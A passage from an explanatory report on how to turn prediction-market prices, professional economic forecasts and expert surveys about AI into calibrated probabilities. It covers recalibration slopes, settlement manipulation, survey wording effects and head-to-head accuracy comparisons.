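The platforms systematically overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If half of the 70% forecasts came true 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the whole set would look perfectly calibrated. An AI that has to price a single contract therefore needs the track record for that kind of contract.

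### Correcting for subject and time

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration separately by subject, time to settlement and size of trade. The data cover 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the equation

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the price and P is the probability that best fits the outcomes. The number b is the recalibration slope. The intercept, a, captures errors in one direction, as when the prices of Yes contracts are too high across the board. With a at zero, a slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias in another form.

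These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

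A contract at 70 cents has log odds of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.847. For trades more than a month from settlement, Le's average slope across all subjects is 1.32. Multiplying the log odds by that slope gives 1.118, or a probability of about 75%. For a political contract between a week and a month from settlement, the slope is 1.83, which gives log odds of 1.551, or a probability of about 82%.

Both calculations ignore the intercept. In Le's political groups, the intercept averaged almost zero, but its typical size was 0.21 in either direction. Subtracting or adding that amount would put the political contract at 79% or 85%.

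The pattern doesn't depend on the equation, because it also appeared when Le fitted curves that assumed only that higher prices go with higher probabilities. At a price of 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events 69%. Le suggests that weather traders overreact to forecasts in the last two days before settlement, and that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near 50 cents. The data cannot confirm either explanation. Locked-up money cannot fully explain the political pattern, because the slope was still 1.48 with less than a day left before settlement.

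### How much of the correction to apply

Part of the result holds on both exchanges. Over the time bands that Le could compare, the political slope averaged 1.61 on Kalshi and 1.45 on Polymarket, while sports and cryptocurrency were much closer to 1 on both. But more than a month before settlement, Polymarket's political slope was only 1.08, so a price of 70 cents would mean a probability of 71%.

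The slope of 1.83 also depends on Le's choice to weight each trade by its number of contracts. On Kalshi, the large political trades took place at prices especially close to 50%. Trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for single-contract trades. No such difference held up on Polymarket. If every trade counts equally, Kalshi's political slope between two days and a week before settlement falls from 1.83 to about 1.29, and the corrected probability falls from 82% to 75%.

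Millions of trades also provide less evidence than they seem to, because many of them depend on the same event. Thousands of people may buy the same election contract at 62 cents, and if the favourite wins, every one of those trades counts as an underpriced favourite. When Le allowed for trades that share an event, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so roughly 2,500 of these trades provide as much information as one independent trade. By this estimate, Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Le estimates that around half of the variation in slopes between groups is noise.

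The bias may also shrink as traders learn about it, because those who trust Le's figures can profit by buying political favourites. Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that Kalshi's bias was already diminishing, and Whelan, in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, predicts that both biases and fees will decline. The market has also grown since Le's data ended, with combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rising from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

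These are good reasons to apply only part of the correction. One of Le's checks used only contracts that traded in all four of a set of broader time bands, from the last day to more than a month out. In that check, the political slope between a week and a month before settlement was 1.34. An estimate of about 76% is therefore easier to defend than 82% for a Kalshi political contract at 70 cents in that period. An AI should not borrow a slope for subjects outside the table. Le's model predicted poorly for subjects missing from the data used to fit it, and in military conflict the known error is that prices are too high, which calls for a different correction.

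### Very cheap contracts, makers and takers

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95. *Makers and Takers* fills much of that gap, because about two-thirds of its 313,972 prices were 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more. The prices came from 46,282 Kalshi contracts, with data up to April 2025, and all were from the last ten days before the market closed.

People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5 cents happens only about 2% of the time. This fits the *PNAS* study's finding of good calibration, because 5% and 2% look almost the same on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. But an AI that used the raw price as its forecast would give the rare event more than twice its true probability.

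Makers earned better returns than takers. Bürgi and colleagues explain this with a model in which takers hold more extreme beliefs. Someone who is sure that Yes is a bargain at 32 cents will pay 32 cents at once, rather than offer 30 and risk finding no seller. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so the model fits the results only if traders also slightly overestimate small probabilities. If the last trade was at 4 cents and the best bid is 1 cent, an AI should be especially wary of the 4 cents, which may show only what one eager buyer was willing to pay.

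### The 2024 election

Clinton and Huang reach a much less favourable verdict in *Prediction Markets?*. They studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome "better than chance", compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

Those percentages don't measure calibration. If a market counts as correct when its price is on the right side of 50%, a perfectly calibrated exchange with every favourite at 67 cents will score 67%, and one with every favourite at 93 cents will score 93%. The exchanges also listed different contracts, so Polymarket may have had more races that were hard to call.

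Their evidence on price movements is more troubling. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps peaked in the final two weeks, when attention was greatest. Daily price changes were often negatively correlated, so a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. This suggests that some moves came from traders reacting to each other rather than to news. If the price of a political contract jumps overnight and an AI can find no reason for it, the average of the last few days may be a better anchor than the latest price.

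### Contracts that look alike

Price gaps between exchanges are common outside elections too. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) matched contracts across ten platforms in a dataset of more than 100,000 events. Contracts with equivalent terms differed in price by 2% to 4% on average, even after allowing for trading costs.

Price gaps between exchanges can persist even when traders could profit from closing them. If Yes costs 60 cents on one exchange and No costs 36 cents on another, buying both costs 96 cents and pays $1 whatever the outcome, provided both exchanges settle the question the same way. But the trader has to leave the money on both exchanges until settlement, and a gain of 4 cents may not be worth a year's wait. If the exchanges settle the question differently, the trader could lose all 96 cents.

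That risk exists because each exchange writes its own rules. Kalshi's contract on the highest temperature in New York used the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year stood at 5%. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a similar Kalshi contract stood at 7%, but it was on whether the organisation would declare an international public-health emergency. If an AI averaged the two prices, the result would not be an estimate of the probability of either event.

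Before using a price, an AI should check the contract's rules for three things that Gebele and Matthes identify: the source that decides the outcome, the exact deadline, and what happens in exceptional cases such as a postponement. If the contract doesn't match the question, its price may still be usable as a limit. For example, if a candidate cannot win the presidency without a particular state, the price of a contract on winning that state sets a ceiling on the probability of winning the presidency.

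### Manipulation

Someone who wants a candidate to look popular can push up the price of the candidate's contracts by buying them. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises research which found that such attempts had only brief effects. Other traders profit by betting against the distorted price, and their bets push it back. Decker offers indirect support from Polymarket, where traders who win a bet tend to spend the winnings on other markets they already follow. Those markets receive extra money by chance, but it did not change their prices in the short run. A deliberate attack on a thinly traded contract could still distort its price for a few hours, so an AI should not rely on a price from a single moment.

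Traders can also manipulate the outcome itself, because a contract pays according to its settlement source and some sources are easy to influence. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract, launched in February 2026, that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. A trader who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds and change the result. After the launch, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The increase was largest when the contract was priced near 50 cents, when a small move in Bitcoin could decide the outcome. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if no news had caused it.

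The researchers labelled the 10% of windows with the most unusual bursts of trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When a burst went against a side with a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This comparison overstates the effect of manipulation, because a burst large enough to stand out will often move the price even when nobody intends to manipulate it. Better evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far, and the unusual trading largely disappeared.

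A calibration study can easily miss this, because upward and downward pushes cancel out and a few thousand bad settlements are hard to detect among a million good ones. The weakness also extends beyond Bitcoin. Servan-Schreiber mentions recent scandals over manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. An AI should be most suspicious when settlement depends on one instrument, one moment or one person's report, and when traders have much more at stake than it would cost to influence that source. In such cases the market price may be a fair estimate of how the contract will settle but a poor estimate of the event itself, such as the weather.

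## Professional forecasts and expert surveys: judgments without a bet behind them

If a bank economist publishes a poor forecast, nobody can move it closer to the truth by betting against it, so it stands until the economist revises it. An AI that uses professional forecasts therefore has to correct for their errors itself, and the best guide to those errors is the forecasters' track record.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, comes closest to what an AI needs. Most of its members start from a mathematical model and adjust the result by judgment. For inflation and growth, they give both a single figure and a set of ranges with probabilities that add up to 100%. In May 2024, for example, they put the chance that core inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year at 40% on average, according to Liberty Street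 Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). An AI can add up the probabilities of the ranges above a threshold to find the chance that inflation exceeds it.

Most economic forecasts are single figures. Before each major data release, the news agency Bloomberg collects forecasts from economists and publishes the median, which traders call the consensus. A consensus of 0.3% for monthly inflation does not show how likely 0.4% is.

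A forecaster's single figure is also not always the center of their own probability distribution. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared SPF members' single figures with the probabilities the same people gave. Where the two differed, the single figures tended to be more optimistic. If a source publishes both, an AI should use the probabilities.

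### From a point forecast to a probability

Past errors supply the missing uncertainty. Write m for the forecast, b for the average past error (outcome minus forecast), s for the standard deviation of those errors, and c for the threshold. If the errors roughly follow a normal curve, then

P(outcome > c) = 1 − Φ((c − m − b)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z.

One Kalshi contract covered whether US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April 2025. The government rounds the monthly figure to one decimal place, so the published figure had to be at least 0.4%, which requires an unrounded rise of at least 0.35%. If the consensus was 0.3%, and past errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, then (0.35 − 0.30)/0.1 = 0.5, and the probability is 31%. The midpoint of the Kalshi prices was 30%. An AI that ignored the rounding would have used 0.30%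 as the threshold and answered 50%.

The past errors must come from forecasts made equally far ahead, because economists miss next year's inflation by much more than next month's. The Federal Reserve prints a table of average past errors alongside its quarterly projections, and the Philadelphia Fed publishes the errors of the SPF. An AI should not use the spread of the economists' forecasts as s, because the economists all read the same data and can agree closely while all being wrong.

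The normal curve also understates the chance of large misses. For a distant threshold, an AI can instead count how many past forecasts missed by enough to cross it. With 40 years of annual forecasts, though, the result may depend on whether the sample includes one or two bad years, such as 2021.

### How wide economists' ranges should be

SPF members state their own uncertainty, so researchers can check whether they understate it. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, describes a test on surveys from 1982 to 2022. The researchers divided each squared forecast error by the variance of the forecaster's own distribution. This ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it averaged between 2 and 4 for both growth and inflation. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below 1, so forecasters were slightly more accurate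 than they expected.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a ratio of 4 means the standard deviation should have been twice as large. The next table applies this to a forecaster who expects inflation of 2.6% next year, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Standard deviation used | Chance of inflation above 3% | Chance of inflation above 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as stated | 21% | 0.3% |
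| 0.71, if the true ratio is 2 | 29% | 2.4% |
| 1.0, if the true ratio is 4 | 34% | 8% |

The correction changes the chance of 3% inflation moderately and the chance of 4% inflation far more. It is also uncertain, because the ratio for growth was clearly above 1 only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and the margin of error for inflation included 1 at every forecast horizon. An AI should therefore at most roughly double the standard deviation. It should widen it less when using the panel's average distribution, which is already wider than a typical member's because the members disagree.

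Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but right 23% of the time.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute the errors to forecasters trusting their private information too much. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that individual forecasters also revise their forecasts too far. If one bank's economist raises an inflation forecast by half a point, an AI should expect part of the change to prove mistaken. Broer and Kohlhas note that deliberate exaggeration, as well as overconfidence, could explain this.

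### What forecasters gain from being bold or cautious

Economists have a reason to stay near the consensus, because being wrong along with everyone else damages their reputation less than being wrong alone. Forecasters who need publicity have a reason to depart from it, because people who correctly predict a crash are remembered in the press. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in 1999 that forecasters at independent firms, which gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus.

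Owen Lamont found that forecasters in *Business Week*'s annual survey, which printed their names, made more extreme forecasts as they grew older and better established. Tom Stark ran the same test on the SPF, which does not reveal who made which forecast, and did not find the pattern. This suggests that some of the extreme forecasts in the named survey were meant to attract attention, which is a reason to prefer anonymous panels. When a panel does publish names, the median is a better anchor than the forecast that made the headlines.

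Officials' forecasts tend to be too cautious. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts separated likely events from unlikely ones very well, but their probabilities were too close to 50%. A likely reason is that an analyst who says 95% and is wrong has to explain the error to a minister, while one who says 75% does not. Probabilities from such a source need a recalibration slope above 1, which moves them away from 50%.

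Caution can also come from the way a consensus works. Prakash Loungani, of the International Monetary Fund, found that private forecasters had predicted, a year ahead, only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s. Herding may explain some of this, but honest forecasters would also have missed most of the recessions. If the consensus for growth is 1.5% and the standard deviation of past errors is 1.5 points, the chance that the economy shrinks is 16%. The consensus will not fall below zero until most forecasters think a recession is more likely than not.

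### Weather, epidemics and elections

Weather services produce probabilities directly. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so a service runs its computer model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 30 of 50 runs, the raw probability is 60%. The service then adjusts this figure using past forecasts, because the runs tend to be too similar.

Forecasters were well calibrated even when they relied much more on judgment, as Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 from more than 17,000 rain forecasts in Chicago. But incentives can distort forecasts. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found in 2008 that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, overstated small chances of rain, presumably because viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. An AI should take its rain probabilities from a national weather service if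 it can.

Research teams usually publish epidemic forecasts as quantiles. If the 90th percentile of a forecast is 5,000 deaths, the team puts the chance of more than 5,000 at 10%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a project working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined the forecasts of dozens of teams, and the combination was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Errors in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in those made one week ahead.

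Election models average the polls and then simulate the election thousands of times, adding random polling errors each time. A candidate's probability of winning is the share of simulations they win. That probability can depend heavily on whether the simulated polling errors in different states tend to go in the same direction. On the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance and the Princeton Election Consortium gave him about 1%, using much the same polls. FiveThirtyEight's model allowed for larger errors shared between states. Presidential elections are too rare to show whether 29% was right, so an AI should examine what an election model assumes about shared errors before relying on it.

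### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Political analysts may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and can then argue about the outcome, whereas weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Tetlock then collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Events the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. The experts did no better in their own fields than well-read outsiders, and simple rules, such as predicting that current trends would continue, did at least as well as most of them.

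Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable judgment where events follow regular patterns and feedback is quick. That would explain why Chicago's weather forecasters did well and Tetlock's experts did badly. It also fits the economists, who get monthly feedback on their short-range forecasts but little on their two-year forecasts. At short range they are, if anything, underconfident. When an AI is deciding whether to defer to a specialist, the specialist's title matters less than whether they have made many similar forecasts and soon learned the results.

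Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later looked for people who forecast well. Their Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, most of which were decided within a year. The project called the top 2% of them "superforecasters".

Several things made the project's forecasts accurate. The project selected superforecasters by their scores and ignored their credentials. Most of them did not fall back to the average the following year, as they would have if their scores had been due to luck. The project also put them in teams together, where they shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. In experiments that randomly assigned ordinary volunteers, teamwork and about an hour's training in probability each improved accuracy. The best forecasters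 updated often and in small steps. The project also combined many people's forecasts, which cancelled out individual errors.

An AI will seldom find a superforecast for its question, and hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the AI should defer to a superforecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment had already objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), that the human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024 and that the AI systems answered different questions. But Good Judgment sells superforecasts, and AI systems have since done as well as superforecasters in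 other contests. On short-term questions, a strong AI can reasonably give a superforecaster's judgment as much weight as its own.

### Surveys about the future of AI

Many questions about AI won't be resolved for decades, so an AI has no track record it can use to correct experts' answers. It can still check whether those answers are consistent with each other.

The best-known survey is the one that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for October 2023. The organisers wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. According to AI Impacts, they received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

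Critics have suggested that people worried about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid respondents, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was the same among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of advanced AI. This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly thought about the subject before.

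The wording of the questions is a much bigger problem. The organisers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The question format also affected the forecasts. When the survey fixed a probability and asked for a year, respondents put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, but when it fixed a year and asked for a probability, their answers implied 34 years. The organisers had assigned the versions at random, so the difference came from the format.

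An AI that looks up "the experts' date" could therefore find 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 in a single survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight, and estimates that the median expert puts full automation at 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than any single date, but it covers only what machines could do, because the survey told respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt them.

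Answers also shift from year to year. The 50% date for tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate 2019 survey, questioned some of the 2016 respondents again and found that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

### Estimates of catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey on catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives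 the experts' forecasts.

| Survey | Event | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | AI researchers | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through humans' inability to control AI | AI researchers | 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
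| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | Experts | 2% |

The top two rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event should have had the lower probability. Different people answered the two questions, but the organisers chose them at random from the same group.

Wording can matter even more when probabilities are very small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an experiment that the institute ran on members of the public. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Their answer was about 750,000 times smaller, roughly one in 15 million, when they were asked for a "1-in-X" chance and given examples such as death by lightning.

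AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were confused in this way. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. That argument is persuasive for AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but relying on a small percentage from a survey of the public would be rash.

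### Reading the LEAP figures

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that disagreement among the panel's 339 experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. According to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered that survey included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks.

The latest forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date for AGI as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The definition requires a system that beats the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

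Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An AI asked for the probability of AGI by 2050 should multiply the two figures:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The probability is 20% by 2039 and passes 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline. This is an approximation, because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other.

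The question also asked whether most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as whether it exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal explains why the difference matters, using an earlier LEAP question about scenarios for AI progress. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and expects the panel to misjudge what happened one time in ten. The chance that the panel will report rapid progress is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 26%. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

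### How the settled questions came out

Of the 172 questions in the Persuasion Tournament, 38 have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a rule that extended current trends. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored the rule.

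The biggest misses were on AI. The next table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

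All four outcomes depended on the same progress in language models, so the errors in forecasting them are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Both groups made the opposite error about green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

LEAP's panelists knew about the earlier surprises and still forecast progress that was too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in Wave 4 they forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark for 2026, and that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In Wave 8 they forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4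 hours. The testing organisation METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. LEAP's experts had been more optimistic but disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less.

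Todd also finds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Not every group underestimated the benchmarks. A survey for 2025 attracted people who follow AI closely, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. An AI therefore has good reason to shift a general expert panel's forecasts of AI capabilities towards faster progress, but the same shift would be a mistake for forecasts of AI's economic effects.

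The settled questions don't help us choose between the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. In the tournament, people who were more accurate on the short-term questions held much the same range of views about long-term risks as those who were less accurate.

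## Which source was more accurate on the same events

Researchers have scored prediction markets against economists, company analysts, election models, epidemiologists and bookmakers on the same events. Most of these comparisons cover only a year or two, which is often too short to separate two good sources. Suppose one source always gives the true probability p and another always gives p + d. If o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the second source's squared error is larger by

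(p + d − o)² − (p − o)² = d² + 2d(p − o).

This difference averages d², but it varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). Over n independent events, the average difference reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking it seriously, when

n = 16p(1 − p)/d².

Detecting that a source is always 10 percentage points off takes about 400 events with probabilities near 50%, and detecting a 5-point error takes about 1,600. Most of the published comparisons use fewer than 300 events.

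### Interest rates and inflation

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi with the sources economists normally use, on events since 2022. For the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, one of those sources was the Survey of Market Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs about every six weeks. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was very similar to the survey's.

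The next table gives average absolute errors on the day of the announcement, in percentage points. The usual source is fed funds futures for rate decisions and the Bloomberg consensus for the other rows. The price of a fed funds futures contract reflects the average interest rate that traders expect over a month. Kalshi's mode is the outcome with the highest price, and its mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their prices.

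| Event | Usual source | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate decision | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

The zeros mean that Kalshi's favourite outcome was right at every meeting. The difference from futures is statistically significant, but it comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate by half a point and many forecasters expected a quarter. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reports that this was the only decision the other forecasters got wrong between 2022 and June 2025, a period with 28 scheduled meetings. If the Federal Reserve had cut by a quarter point, Kalshi would have had the only miss.

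A perfect record for the mode is also weak evidence that the probabilities were good, since a correct favourite at 51% counts the same as one at 95%. The Kalshi mean does depend on the probabilities, and its average error matched that of futures. Its root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was slightly worse, at 0.03 against 0.02 for futures. A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Prediction Markets vs Futures Markets*, compared Polymarket with probabilities calculated from futures over 26 meetings from February 2023 to March 2026. The average gap was not distinguishable from zero.

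Kalshi has a practical advantage because it prices each outcome separately, while a futures price gives only an average. Converting that average into probabilities usually means assuming that only two outcomes are possible. For the September 2025 meeting, this method put 75% on a quarter-point cut and 25% on no change, which implies an average cut of about 0.19 points. A 60% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 7.5% chance of a half-point cut would give the same average, but Kalshi's prices distinguish between the two cases.

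For headline inflation, Kalshi's error was 15% to 22% lower than the consensus forecast's, depending on the Kalshi figure used. The evidence is modest because Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons, covering three statistics, three Kalshi figures and two measures of error. Kalshi's error was significantly lower at the 10% level in three, all for headline inflation, and chance alone would produce nearly two significant results on average. Some of the economists in the consensus may also have submitted their forecasts days before the Kalshi prices were recorded.

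Kalshi's own study is much more favourable. Kalshi (2025) announced that its forecasts beat Wall Street's by 40%. The company earns fees when people trade, so it gains from a reputation for accuracy. *Three cobblers can outwit Zhuge Liang?* (Kalshi Research, 2025), a translation of the study, covers just over 25 releases of annual inflation from February 2023 to mid-2025. When the market and the consensus differed a week before a release, the market was closer 75% of the time. The study's percentages are consistent with the market being closer in 12 of 16 disagreements. A forecaster with no advantage would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

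The study reports that Kalshi's error was 50% lower than the consensus's during "shocks". But it defines a major shock as a month in which the consensus missed by more than 0.2 points, so it selects the months when the consensus did badly. If two equally good forecasters had errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a correlation of 0.5, the second's average error would be about 47% smaller than the first's in months when the first missed by more than 0.2 points. The same selection should make the consensus look better than Kalshi in calm months, yet the study found them about equal. So Kalshi probably had some advantage, but the figure for shocks greatly exaggerates it.

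Kalshi's prices may be most useful for what they imply about unusual outcomes. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, studied 46 releases of monthly headline inflation and 39 of core inflation. When the previous month's figure came in 0.1 points above the Reuters consensus, Kalshi's probability that the next figure would exceed 0.3% was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even after Angelini adjusted for the new consensus. Kalshi's probabilities also helped predict high-inflation months when Kalshi's mean forecast was close to the consensus. An AI that converts a consensus into a probability using the same past errors every month would miss this information.

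Stefan Nagel, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, gave a similar assessment when the Kent Clark Center surveyed economists about prediction markets. He thought the markets were probably a little better, but not "substantially" better, and clearly more timely.

### Company earnings

In September 2025 Polymarket began offering contracts on whether a company's earnings per share would exceed the average analyst forecast. The contract fixes that forecast when trading opens, typically about eight days before the company reports. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers the first two months, which included 299 contracts.

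The day before the earnings announcement, Polymarket's price was on the right side of 50% for 77% of 294 companies. Analysts were right for 62% of 171 companies. Gómez-Cram and colleagues had to infer the analysts' predictions from changes to their forecasts, counting a forecast raised after trading opened as predicting a beat and one lowered as predicting a miss. The two percentages therefore cover different sets of companies and somewhat different questions.

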